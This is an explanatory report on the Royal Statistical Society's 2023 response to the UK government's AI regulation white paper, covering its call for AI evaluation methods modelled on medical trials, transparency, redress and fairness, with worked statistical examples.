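# The Royal Statistical Society's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

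## What did the government propose, and how did the Royal Statistical Society respond?

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) is a British professional society for statisticians and data scientists, with over 10,000 members in June 2023. It sets professional standards, grants chartered status and accredits university degrees, according to its *RSS Position Paper* (2025). On 21 June 2023, it sent the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) a 12-page response to the government's white paper on regulating artificial intelligence. (A white paper sets out government policy proposals, often for consultation.) In its *RSS response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper* (2023), the society called the policy "broadly well-intentioned and heading in the right direction" and concentrated on what it thought was missing. It thought the biggest gap was the lack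 of an agreed way to evaluate AI systems, which would involve gathering and analysing evidence on how well a system performs and what effect its use has.

### The white paper's design

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. It followed a policy paper of July 2022, on which more than 130 organisations and individuals had commented. British law already covered much of what AI systems do, through rules on equality, data protection, product safety and consumer rights. But different regulators enforced those rules, and some risks fell between their remits. The white paper illustrated the problem with a fictional insurer that wants to use AI to set its premiums. The insurer cannot work out on its own how data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law apply together,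 so it delays its product.

The government proposed to keep the existing regulators and give them all the same principles. It rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing expert bodies. It also declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. Regulators would instead consider how a system is used, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop would face lighter treatment than a similar one used in medical diagnosis. The government defined AI systems as adaptive, because they learn patterns from data that people often cannot easily discern, and autonomous, because some can make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control.

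The five principles, as the government defined them, come to this:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably throughout their life cycle, and the people responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should receive suitable information about a system, such as when and why an organisation uses it, and should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that matches the risk.
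- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or produce unfair results in markets.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility across the life cycle.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

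The white paper's principles had no legal force, and regulators were to apply them using their existing powers. The UK government said the scheme would not at first create new rights or new routes to redress, so anyone with a complaint about an AI decision would have to rely on existing law. Ministers argued that early legislation could burden businesses and slow the government's response to new technology.

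After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action on a particular one. The government reserved the right to drop the idea if monitoring suggested that the voluntary arrangement worked, so ministers had not committed to the duty when respondents commented on it in spring 2023.

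With many regulators interpreting the same five principles, coherence was an obvious worry. The government planned to carry out some tasks centrally, on behalf of all of them. Section 3.3.1 of the white paper lists seven of these central functions:

- monitoring and evaluating the framework as a whole
- helping regulators to apply the principles coherently, with central guidance
- assessing risks across sectors and keeping a risk register for the whole economy
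- supporting innovators, including through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised arrangement in which a firm tries out a product with a regulator's help before full release
- educating businesses and the public
- horizon scanning, which means watching for new developments in AI
- keeping the framework compatible with other countries' rules

Government units would do this work to begin with. Ministers left open whether an independent body should take it over in the longer term.

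The plan was most tentative about foundation models, the large models that developers train on large amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which generate text, are the best-known kind. The UK government acknowledged that foundation models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but judged it "premature" to regulate them specifically. It did suggest that the state might require developers to report models above a certain size, because the computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than data or talent.

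### The consultation

The consultation opened with the white paper and closed twelve weeks later, on 21 June 2023, the day the society sent its response. DSIT asked 33 questions, of which 12 were multiple-choice and 21 were open-ended. The turnout figures come from the government's formal reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which ministers had promised within six months of the white paper but published after ten, on 6 February 2024.

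DSIT received 409 written responses, 232 through an online survey and 177 by email. Officials discarded 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam, which left 359. Of these, 132 came from businesses, trade unions and trade associations, 63 from individuals, 39 from universities, research organisations and think tanks, 37 from small and medium-sized firms, 28 from charities and campaign groups, 23 from regulators, 13 from legal and professional advisers, and 24 from respondents classed as "other". Learned societies had no separate category. Officials also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings.

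These numbers are a poor measure of public opinion, and the UK government did not present them as one. It warned that the sample might not represent the public, and noted that several creative-industry bodies had sent identical or very similar responses about copyright, which it analysed in the same way as all the others. In the government's reply, "a majority of respondents" means a majority of those who chose to write and who answered the question. The society is not on the published list of respondents, which covers only the online survey, so it presumably sent its document by email.

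### The society's submission

The Royal Statistical Society's response has two parts. In the first, which is about three pages long, the Society set out four priorities: investment in methods for evaluating AI, with a new centre for the purpose; a publicly funded unit of open source developers, who write software that anyone may inspect and reuse; stronger government leadership that draws on organisations with deep expertise; and a clear strategic direction. In the second, it answered the government questions on which it had a view.

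The response gives very unequal space to its main points. Most of the first part is about evidence and evaluation, where the society took the history of British health research as its model. The society had already asked for the open source unit in 2021, during work on an AI "roadmap". It called for leadership because it doubted that separate regulators could cope with the scale of the task. Strategic direction has no paragraph of its own, and the society conceded in its introduction that policy on this point seemed to have moved since March.

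As an example of how fast events were moving, the society noted that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was now speaking of making the UK the home of global AI safety regulation. He had done so at London Tech Week on 12 June, nine days before the consultation closed. The government's tone had begun to change by 18 May, when the Guardian published a report about Sunak and "guard rails" for AI. Carnegie UK (2023), another respondent, linked to that report in its June submission. By contrast, the white paper's first stated objective was growth, and it mentioned a new Foundation Model Taskforce chiefly as a way to build British capability and harness the technology's benefits. Anyone who objected line by line to the March text risked criticising a policy that the government was already revising, and the society said it concentrated on gaps because events were moving so fast.

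The RSS had apparently reacted to the white paper before its June response. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells (2023), a law scholar at Bristol, listed the society alongside the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, among early reactions critical "to different degrees" of the white paper's lack of regulatory ambition. He did not specify what the society had objected to or how strongly. He thought the government hoped to regulate AI "without doing anything much at all", a far harsher verdict than anything the society wrote in June.

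The society answered 27 of the 33 questions. The six it skipped included question 19, which was meant for regulators, and question L3, which was meant for businesses that develop, use or sell AI. It also skipped question 3, on whether people harmed by AI have adequate routes to redress, but answered question 4, on how to improve those routes. It did not answer question L1, on the difficulties regulators might face in applying the principles across different AI systems.

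The other two questions the society left unanswered, F2 and F3, matter more. In F2, DSIT asked whether measuring computing power could help in governing foundation models, and in F3 whether other approaches would work better. By skipping both, the society took no position on the white paper's one specific suggestion for the largest models. F1 asked about the challenges that foundation models pose for regulators trying to determine legal responsibility, and the society answered in a single sentence: "The technology-neutral, outcomes-based approach advanced needs more commitment." This does not address who should be responsible for harm when one company builds a model and another deploys it. Elsewhere, the society did mention language models' tendency to cite sources that do not exist, and it complained that the government had been slow to see the models' importance. It may have said little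 about liability law and the governance of computing power because they are some way from statisticians' expertise, but both were central questions of AI policy by June 2023.

### Three bodies for comparison

Three other professional bodies published their full responses, which makes it possible to set their answers beside the society's.

The Academy of Medical Sciences (2023), which represents biomedical and health research through an elected Fellowship, responded only on AI in healthcare and medical research. It drew on its Fellows, members of its leadership programmes and its earlier policy work. The Academy is not a regulator, but unlike the RSS it answered question 19, passing on concerns about the capacity of the agency that regulates medicines and medical devices.

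The National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of 43 professional engineering organisations that together represent 450,000 engineers, produced *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which leads the partnership, had already welcomed the five principles in its *Academy comments on new AI white paper*. The centre drew on its work since 2019 on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems, and on a roundtable on 5 June 2023 led by the computing society BCS and attended by the government's Office for AI.

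The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) is a professional society with over 155,000 members in 148 countries, according to its *Written evidence (ACT0015)* to a House of Lords committee. It sent its response, *AI regulation* (2023), a day before the deadline, with advice from its policy panels on digital technology, healthcare, innovation and skills, and safety.

These three are not representative of all learned societies. Two represent engineers, and the third represents a single field of application. The Operational Research Society, whose discipline is closer to statistics than any of theirs, and the Physiological Society both responded through the online survey.

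A drafting error also complicates the comparison on transparency. DSIT first asked whether requiring organisations to make clear when they use AI would "adequately ensure transparency". It corrected this to "improve transparency" on 4 July 2023, after the consultation had closed, because a stakeholder had pointed out mistakes in the list of questions, according to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023). The Royal Statistical Society answered the original, more demanding question, while the Academy of Medical Sciences and the National Engineering Policy Centre answered the milder one. The society's doubts that disclosure is sufficient are therefore compatible with the other two bodies' view that it would help.

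## Why did the society want a national centre for evaluating AI?

The Royal Statistical Society reasoned that more and more businesses would want to use AI systems and would need an agreed way to judge what those systems achieve, which they lacked in 2023. British medicine had faced a similar gap in the early 1990s, when funders were paying for many trials but nobody had clear responsibility for the methods of weighing costs against benefits. Public investment closed that gap and, in the society's view, made Britain a world leader in evaluating health care. The society therefore asked for "a commensurate investment" in a centre for AI evaluation methodology. It did not suggest a budget or say who should run the centre.

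The society also thought the government's five principles would depend on this work. A regulator cannot tell whether a system is safe without evidence of how it performs. Fairness is even harder to assess, because an average can hide how benefits and harms differ between groups. Someone seeking redress for an AI decision also needs evidence that the system went wrong.

### Three cases from medicine

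The society's oldest medical example is thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The society wrote that before the disaster, claims about a drug's safety and efficacy rested on authority rather than adequately controlled trials, and that AI would be in a similar position without proper evaluation.

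Thalidomide is at least as good an argument for compulsory testing before sale, which the society did not ask for in 2023, as for a research centre. British researchers had run a randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in the 1940s, so a good method was available well before thalidomide went on sale, but there was no obligation to use such methods. Governments responded to the disaster by requiring evidence before a drug could be sold.

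The society's main precedent was the Health Technology Assessment programme, which the NHS set up in 1993 to produce research on the costs, effectiveness and broader impact of treatments for the people who use, manage and provide care. The society called it "a massive success" but gave no figures. As the society described it, the programme produced evidence about particular treatments, whereas the society wanted a centre for methodology. The two overlap, since anyone who evaluates a treatment has to decide which outcomes to count and how long to follow patients. But a methodology centre could publish excellent guidance while businesses kept buying untested AI products.

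The third case, the RECOVERY trial, shows what good evaluation can achieve quickly. From March 2020 the University of Oxford coordinated tests of possible Covid-19 treatments in patients at 176 NHS organisations. RECOVERY was a platform trial, in which several treatments share one protocol and one comparison group, and researchers can drop a treatment or add another without starting again. A web-based system randomly assigned each consenting patient to usual care alone, or to usual care plus one of the drugs that were suitable for the patient and in stock at the hospital. Twice as many patients received usual care alone as received any single drug. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

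Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported the results for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported those for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. In the table, a rate ratio below 1 means patients given the drug died at a lower rate than patients on usual care. The ratios for dexamethasone are adjusted for age because the patients given it were, by chance, 1.1 years older on average than those on usual care.

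| Patients | Deaths with drug | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% of 1,561 | 25.0% of 3,155 | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% of 2,104 | 25.7% of 4,321 | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% of 324 | 41.4% of 683 | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% of 1,279 | 26.2% of 2,604 | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
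| Dexamethasone, no oxygen | 17.8% of 501 | 14.0% of 1,034 | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

Laboratory work and uncontrolled studies had raised hopes for hydroxychloroquine, but the investigators saw no benefit and stopped enrolling patients for it on 5 June 2020. Dexamethasone did help, which was a surprise because many treatment guidelines had advised against steroids. The investigators announced that result on 16 June, less than 100 days after they first drafted the protocol, and UK practice changed the same day. Dexamethasone saved lives overall, but that average hid results consistent with harm in patients who needed no oxygen, shown in the last row of the table.

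RECOVERY is a strong example, but the society described it wrongly in two places. It credited the trial with showing the effectiveness of "high dose dexamethasone". The dose was 6 mg once a day, which *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abani and colleagues, 2025) calls low. The trial later tested a higher dose, of 20 mg a day for five days and then 10 mg a day for five more. Among patients on simple oxygen or none, 19% of those allocated the higher dose died, against 12% of those allocated usual care. In May 2022, more than a year before the society wrote, the trial's monitoring committee recommended halting the comparison in these patients. Among patients on ventilatory support, there was no clear difference between the death rates, which were 35% and 37%.

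The society also said the RECOVERY trial used "adaptive randomisation", which means changing the odds of assignment during a trial so that more patients get whichever treatment seems to be working. RECOVERY kept its odds fixed, according to Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022), in *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*. The trial was adaptive only in the looser sense that it added and dropped treatments as it ran. Another platform trial, REMAP-CAP, did adapt its odds. In simulations based on RECOVERY's data, Sirkis and colleagues found that adapting the odds would have put more patients on dexamethasone and probably reduced deaths during the trial. But it would also have lowered the chance of detecting a real effect when comparing dexamethasone with usual care alone.

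Neither mistake undermines the argument, but both are awkward in a document about standards of evidence, and the one about the dose could have been dangerous if a reader had acted on it. The society's remark that the trial saved "possibly a million lives" should also be treated with caution, because the estimate depends on how many hospitals around the world adopted the drug, which the trial did not measure.

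### A developer's claims and a system's answers

The society wanted users of AI to be able to judge how trustworthy a developer's claims about a system are, and how trustworthy the system's own conclusions are in a particular situation. It cited no source for this distinction, but the statistician Spiegelhalter (2020) drew almost exactly the same one in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, between claims made about an algorithm and claims made by it. He was the society's president when he gave a talk on the same theme, *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), so the society very probably took the idea from him.

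Spiegelhalter also proposed evaluating algorithms in four phases, parallel to those for drugs. Developers first test the algorithm on stored cases, then compare it with human experts in laboratory conditions. Next, they run controlled trials in the field to find out what difference it makes. Once it is in routine use, it is monitored for problems. This is much more specific than anything in the submission, where the society referred to "the stages which review should go through" without naming them.

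A made-up example shows why the two kinds of trust need different evidence. Suppose a company sells a tool for detecting a disease, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, 2% of whom have the disease. The tool flags 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
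| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The company can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%, because the tool is right about 9,490 people out of 10,000. But a flagged patient wants to know how often a flag is correct, which is 180 times out of 670, or 27%. Most flags are false alarms because there are 49 healthy people for every ill one, so the 5% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of ill people who are correctly flagged. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a tool that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time.

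The 27% figure depends on how many of this clinic's patients are ill. If 20% of patients at the clinic next door are ill, about 82% of the tool's flags there will be correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Its accuracy will be slightly lower, at 94%. A buyer who knows only the advertised accuracy cannot tell these situations apart.

The 95% and the 27% don't measure whether the tool makes anyone better off. That depends on what doctors do with a flag, whether earlier treatment helps, how much harm and expense the 490 false alarms cause, and how many of the 180 cases the clinic would have caught anyway. Finding out requires comparing patients whose doctors use the tool with similar patients whose doctors don't, as the RECOVERY investigators did with drugs. This seems the most persuasive of the society's reasons for looking to medicine.

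### How far the medical analogy holds

In 2023 the society gave little attention to how AI products differ from drugs. A 6 mg dose of dexamethasone is the same in every hospital and every year, but an AI product may be running on a different model next month, and its buyers may use it on people or tasks that its developers never considered. The society's answer on sandboxes outlined an evaluation that ran from "ideation" through proof of product to preparing for regulatory approval, with no later stage.

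The National Engineering Policy Centre came closer to identifying the difficulty, pointing out that metrics such as mean squared error (the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the true values) do not measure a whole system. For example, a model may predict demand for hospital beds very well, but managers may misread its forecasts or receive them too late. The Academy of Medical Sciences called for surveillance after release.

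Medicine already has such surveillance. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they license a drug, and Spiegelhalter's fourth phase is the equivalent for algorithms. The objection therefore applies to treating one trial as final, which good medical evaluators don't do.

Speed is a harder problem, because a developer may replace an AI model before the results of a trial are out. RECOVERY was unusually fast, enrolling enough patients to test dexamethasone in under three months, and its result is still useful years later. If AI models change faster than trials can be completed, evaluators would need tests they can easily repeat on each new version, and a way to decide when a change is large enough to call for a new trial. Both are problems of method, so if verdicts on particular products go out of date quickly, the case for a methodology centre is in one respect stronger for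 AI than it was for drugs.

Evaluating AI also requires agreement on what to measure. Nobody disputed that the RECOVERY trial should aim to reduce deaths, and the NHS could act on the result at once. Businesses buy AI for thousands of different purposes, and a lender and its applicants may well disagree about what a good credit model does. Statisticians can measure the consequences of each definition, but they cannot settle whose interests should count by improving their methods.

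### Research funding, training and sandboxes

The society's answers to the consultation questions give some idea of how the work might be organised. It wanted the research councils, which distribute public money for research, to jointly provide ongoing funding for work on methods, as Britain does with its research centres for clinical trials methodology. Bodies such as the National Physical Laboratory were already developing standards, but the society thought this was not ambitious enough. It also wanted sector regulators to set the stages of review, presumably because a medical device and a credit model need different checks.

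The society also asked for training materials and case studies with enough technical depth for experienced staff, because it expected most people working with AI to be existing employees automating their own systems. These requests were its whole answer to the question about non-regulatory tools for trustworthy AI, among which the white paper had included assurance techniques such as audit and testing. The society returned to those techniques in 2025, when it called for investment in "assurance tooling" to validate models and make their assumptions and inaccuracies clear.

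On regulatory sandboxes the society had more to say. It wanted them to follow the stages of evaluation, as it said the Financial Conduct Authority's approach does, so that a firm would leave with evidence as well as advice. It worried that separate sandboxes run by separate regulators would fragment, and suggested coordinating them from somewhere like the Cabinet Office. Its priorities were:

- consumer products in fields such as general insurance and credit, where the provider does not routinely collect data on protected characteristics such as race or disability
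- products that lead to decisions with important consequences
- products that are the first of their kind, especially in new and high-risk areas
- products that will run at scale with little human oversight
- areas where misinformation can spread fast and do harm

The first item is the one most specific to statistics. A firm that does not know its customers' ethnicity cannot easily check whether its model makes more mistakes about one group than another, but it could find out in a supervised trial. The list as a whole is too broad to be much help in deciding who gets a place, because a great many AI products lead to important decisions or run with little oversight.

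The society's idea about entry is odder. DSIT had asked how to make it easier for firms to take part, and the society answered that entry should be restricted, so that admission would endorse some aspect of a product's development. It wanted public consultation on the criteria. An endorsement might well attract firms, but they would receive it before the testing that could justify it, and customers could easily mistake it for approval of the finished product.

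The government chose a more modest approach, funding £10 million for regulators' capabilities and a pilot advisory service called the AI and Digital Hub, which opened in April 2024. Four regulators ran the hub through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and innovators could bring them questions that involved more than one regulator. The white paper's fictional insurer, unsure which rules applied to its pricing, would have found this useful. But the hub did not test products, so it could not have told the insurer or its customers whether the pricing model worked.

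### The AI Safety Institute and the society's later papers

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, resembles in some ways the centre that the society had requested five months earlier. It has public funding and technical staff, and its main task is evaluation. In May 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, as open source, which comes close to meeting two of the society's requests.

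AISI, however, studies the most advanced AI models, and above all whether they could cause serious harm, for instance by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or by escaping human control. The society had been thinking mainly of organisations that buy an AI tool and want to know whether it works. A model may pass all of AISI's tests and still give bad advice about pensions. AISI has helped develop methods for evaluating AI, but it does not offer the agreed way of judging everyday impact that the society described.

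The Royal Statistical Society drew the same contrast in its position paper of January 2025. It said that most organisations will apply models that others have built, but nearly all will need to evaluate those models and keep monitoring them after deployment. It also proposed that Parliament should put AISI on a statutory footing, and that AISI should ensure that every AI system in Britain, and any system elsewhere that uses British citizens' data, is ethical and open to audit.

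The society devoted one sentence to the proposal for a national centre, and it is hard to see how the centre could work. Its remit would range from frontier models to a shop's stock forecasts, and would cover some companies with no presence in Britain. The proposal also fits poorly with the society's view in 2023 that sector regulators should set the stages of review. Ministers instead chose a narrower focus in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications.

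The Royal Statistical Society later gave a fuller account of good evaluation in *AI is Statistics*, published in March 2026. Its AI task force criticised benchmarks that do not resemble the tasks people use AI for, test data that do not represent the relevant population, and checks that end when a product is released. It recommended that anyone deploying AI where health, liberty, reputation or finances are at stake should find out whether the system is working on data similar to its training data, and should show how it performs when the data change. It also wanted regulators to share a statistical framework covering uncertainty, differences between groups, and robustness. It gave live facial recognition as an example of poor practice, because people sometimes state its accuracy without a margin of error or results for different demographic groups.

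In this paper, the society repeated the story of the Health Technology Assessment programme but no longer asked for a centre. It instead recommended government investment in "collaborations with industry and academia", without explaining the change. Parts of the text seem to be left over from 2023, because the society welcomed priority access to models for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had become AISI more than two years before. It also supported a claim about OpenAI's research with a blog post on Medium. Everett (2026), the society's head of policy, wrote in *Quarterly Policy Blog* that the aim had been to make "a provocative case" and start conversations, which may explain the title. In a footnote, the society conceded that AI also depends on linear algebra, calculus, optimisation and computer science.

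The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) followed on 8 July and is the more practical of the two papers. In it, the society addressed the weakness in its drug analogy, writing that AI systems "are not static products that can be tested once and signed off". It asked regulators to advise organisations to have a set way of testing, before an updated model goes live, whether it matches the one it replaces. It wanted regulators to be able to make firms generate evidence about high-risk systems, which is nearer to the lesson of thalidomide than anything in the 2023 submission. It also proposed a "colour book" on evaluating and using AI in the public sector, modelled on official manuals such as the Green Book on appraising public spending.

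The society no longer wanted AISI to oversee all AI. It described the institute as focused on existential risk, but that description is too narrow, since AISI also works on misuse such as cyberattacks. The society suggested instead that either DSIT or AISI should look for uses of AI that no regulator covers, decide who should regulate them, and check regularly that the chosen regulator has the statistical skill to do so.

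The society gave AI tutors in schools as one example. A tutoring program estimates what a pupil understands from a few answers and uses the estimate to choose what to teach next. If it marks a correct answer wrong because the pupil skipped a step, it may go back over material the pupil already knows, and later estimates build on the mistake. The society said that current tutors do not typically show how uncertain their estimates are, and that a check at launch would not be enough because the program adapts to each pupil. In England, neither Ofsted, which inspects schools, nor Ofqual, which regulates qualifications, has an explicit mandate to assess whether such tools are reliable. The society reported no tests of any tutor and described its account of their limitations as its "understanding" of what is available. Its case that nobody is responsible for checking tutors is therefore stronger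 than its case that they teach badly.

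## Did the society think the five principles would protect people?

The society did not object to any of the five principles but doubted that they went far enough. DSIT asked whether the principles would cover the risks of AI "when implemented effectively", and over half of respondents agreed, according to the UK government. The condition made it easier to agree, because respondents who thought the list was complete could say yes even if they doubted that regulators would act on it. The Royal Statistical Society did not directly answer yes or no. It said that AI systems working together would create more complex problems, and that the definition of fairness was too vague to protect vulnerable groups.

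### Telling people that AI is in use

The society thought a "we use AI" notice would be enough only for services that deal directly with consumers. When businesses trade with each other, people often do not know that a company is using their data, let alone that it is using AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a data company buys shopping records from retailers, uses them to predict who will make an insurance claim, and sells the scores to home insurers. The company could put a notice in every contract, and the insurers would read it. But a customer who receives a high quote deals only with the insurer and has probably never heard of the data company. The society wanted openness about three things, which in this case would be:

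- the data: which shopping records the company uses, where they came from, and whether it has a legal basis for using them
- the code: how the company turns those records into a score
- the use of the outputs: whether an insurer raises the price, refuses cover or just checks the application more carefully, and whether whole neighbourhoods end up paying more

The society proposed risk assessments that would identify people who may be affected by a system they cannot see and provide a way to alert them if necessary. It did not say who would be responsible for this. In the example, the insurer has the customer's address, but the data company knows how the score works.

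The list is sensible, but it undermines the society's exception for consumer services. Telling shoppers that a chatbot uses AI doesn't tell them what data it was trained on or what the shop does with the conversation. People can also learn little about many modern systems from the code, because the systems' behaviour depends mostly on numerical values learned from data. The white paper already went beyond notices, since in an annex the UK government expected regulators to ask for information about a system's purpose, data, logic and lines of accountability. The society's main additions were the legal basis for using the data and the effects on groups.

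The other three bodies also thought a notice had limited value. The National Engineering Policy Centre saw some merit in marking the output of language models, so that a doctor, for example, would treat it with caution. But it asked what difference a label would make to someone riding in a self-driving car, since the label would not show how the system might fail. It added that sometimes the important fact is that a computer made the decision, whether or not it used AI. The IET supported disclosure but warned that notices on every product could be as widely ignored as requests to accept cookies. The Academy of Medical Sciences called disclosure necessary but not sufficient, because people also need to know how an organisation uses AI.

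These answers are closer than they look, because the society was answering the question's original, stricter wording. The Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023) contains the same wording, so at least one other respondent answered that version too. The government later reported that a majority thought disclosure would improve transparency, but that result is less clear than it seems because some respondents had answered the stricter version.

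### Intelligent transparency

The society also wanted companies to publish the evidence that their systems work, following the standards of "intelligent transparency", which it described as "proactively taking an open, clear and accessible approach". The Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates Britain's official statistics, used almost the same words in its *Regulatory guidance on intelligent transparency* (2022), written for government and updated in September 2023.

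The idea comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. The PHG Foundation (2023), a health policy think tank, cited her Reith Lecture "Trust and Transparency" when it questioned whether more transparency would cure public mistrust of medical AI. In 2018, Spiegelhalter summarised her view that disclosure is not enough and that information should be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable.

The disease-detection tool described earlier shows why all four matter. Its advertised accuracy of 95% is easy to find and understand, but that figure is of little use to a patient with a positive result, who needs to know that only 27% of positive results are correct. Nobody outside the company can assess either figure without seeing the test results.

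Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's guidance, a minister who plans to quote a figure should make sure the data are published by the time of the statement, with an explanation of their strengths and limitations. An equivalent rule for AI would require a company to publish the study behind its 95% by the day it starts advertising the number. The society did not state this rule explicitly, and it would be harder to apply to companies. The guidance puts analysts, independent of political influence, in charge of what to publish and when, but a company's statisticians rarely have that power over its marketing. Even government departments need support to follow good practice, and a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation (2025) found that training, clear publishing processes and backing from senior leaders all helped.

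The society warned that some consumer information is already "overwhelmingly detailed" and called user testing essential. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, government-commissioned research on algorithms by BritainThinks, found that participants had little personal interest in the details but still thought every category of information should be publicly available.

Publishing information in layers would satisfy both wishes. Spiegelhalter gave the example of Predict, a website that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. It offers a short verbal summary, followed by graphs and numbers, text and tables about the methods, the mathematics, and the code. Its developers tested the interface repeatedly with users. The society's suggestion that companies might explain how a system is autonomous and adaptive seems less useful, because it would help a regulator decide whether the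 system counts as AI under the white paper's definition but not help a patient decide whether to rely on it.

Engineers and doctors proposed different ways to present the evidence. Contributors to a National Engineering Policy Centre roundtable favoured publishing safety cases, which are written accounts of the hazards of using AI in a particular setting, how serious the risks are and what the developer has done about them. Preparing a safety case is more demanding than providing evidence of validation, because the developer has to look for ways the system could fail. The centre recognised that companies might hold back details to protect their intellectual property, and one contributor thought public bodies should publish theirs first.

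The Academy of Medical Sciences relayed a suggestion for an accreditation mark, awarded by an independent board, with further information for anyone who wants it. A mark is the easiest of these options to understand, but because it is also the hardest to check, patients would have to trust the board. The further information would therefore be very important.

The transparency plans the UK government set out in February 2024 would not help the customer in the insurance example. The government said it would require all its departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, through which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions, and it planned to extend this to the wider public sector over time. For private companies, it promised to keep assessing which measures work, and it was considering transparency requirements for developers of the most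 capable general-purpose models.

### Learning from harm

The society proposed limiting what can be kept from the public once someone has obtained redress. When a company compensates a customer on condition of silence, it is harder for other customers to discover that they have the same problem. The society's model was the drug label, which lists possible harms, how often to expect them, and when not to use the product.

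The secrecy proposal has a drawback that the society did not discuss. Some people want privacy after being harmed, and some companies settle quickly only because the terms are confidential. The proposal would also do nothing for the first person harmed, who would still have to find out that AI was involved and pay for a legal claim.

Settlements also couldn't supply the information that goes on a drug label. To say that a harm affects one user in a thousand, someone has to count both the people harmed and the people exposed. Settlements reveal only a few of the people harmed, and not how many were exposed. One might have expected a society of statisticians to point this out, and to connect the labels to the trials and monitoring it asked for elsewhere.

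The Academy of Medical Sciences identified a more basic gap, the lack of a way to report adverse incidents involving AI. Such reports could reveal a pattern before anyone won a claim, though they would not show how common the harm was either. The Academy also thought accountability was poorly defined, but said the current routes were hard to judge because the health service had introduced few AI algorithms. It suggested developing standards with patients and independently auditing whether organisations follow them. The IET wanted a platform or helpline where consumers could report concerns.

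Most respondents told the UK government that existing routes to redress were inadequate, and some asked for an AI ombudsman. Ministers replied that regulators were already expected to clarify existing routes and that work on liability was continuing, but they did not take up the idea of limiting secrecy. In the white paper, the government had said it would look at how other sectors record failures and near misses, which is close to what the Academy wanted, but it did not commit to a reporting scheme.

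### Why fairness is hard to define

The society said the white paper's definition of fairness was "so unspecific" that it might not protect vulnerable groups. The vagueness was partly deliberate, because the UK government expected each regulator to work out what fairness means in its own sector and to consider how AI might make people more vulnerable. A regulator that wanted to be more specific would soon face a difficult choice, as the following illustration (not from the society's submission) shows.

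A lender uses AI to flag applicants who are likely to default. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of those who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
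| Flags that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

The tool is fair in the sense that a person who would repay is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. But a flag is much less reliable for group B, where half of the flagged applicants would have repaid.

Now suppose the lender improves the tool for group B until 80% of its flags are correct there too, while still catching 160 defaulters. The tool then wrongly flags 40 people in group B, or 5% of the 800 who would repay. Flags are now equally accurate in both groups, but a borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

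The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group who would default, *s* the share of defaulters the tool flags, and *r* the share of flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are (1 − *r*)/*r* wrong ones, so the share of repayers who are wrongly flagged is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *s*.

If *s* and *r* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the groups must have different rates of wrongful flags, unless every flag is correct. In the example, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so group B's rate is a quarter of group A's.

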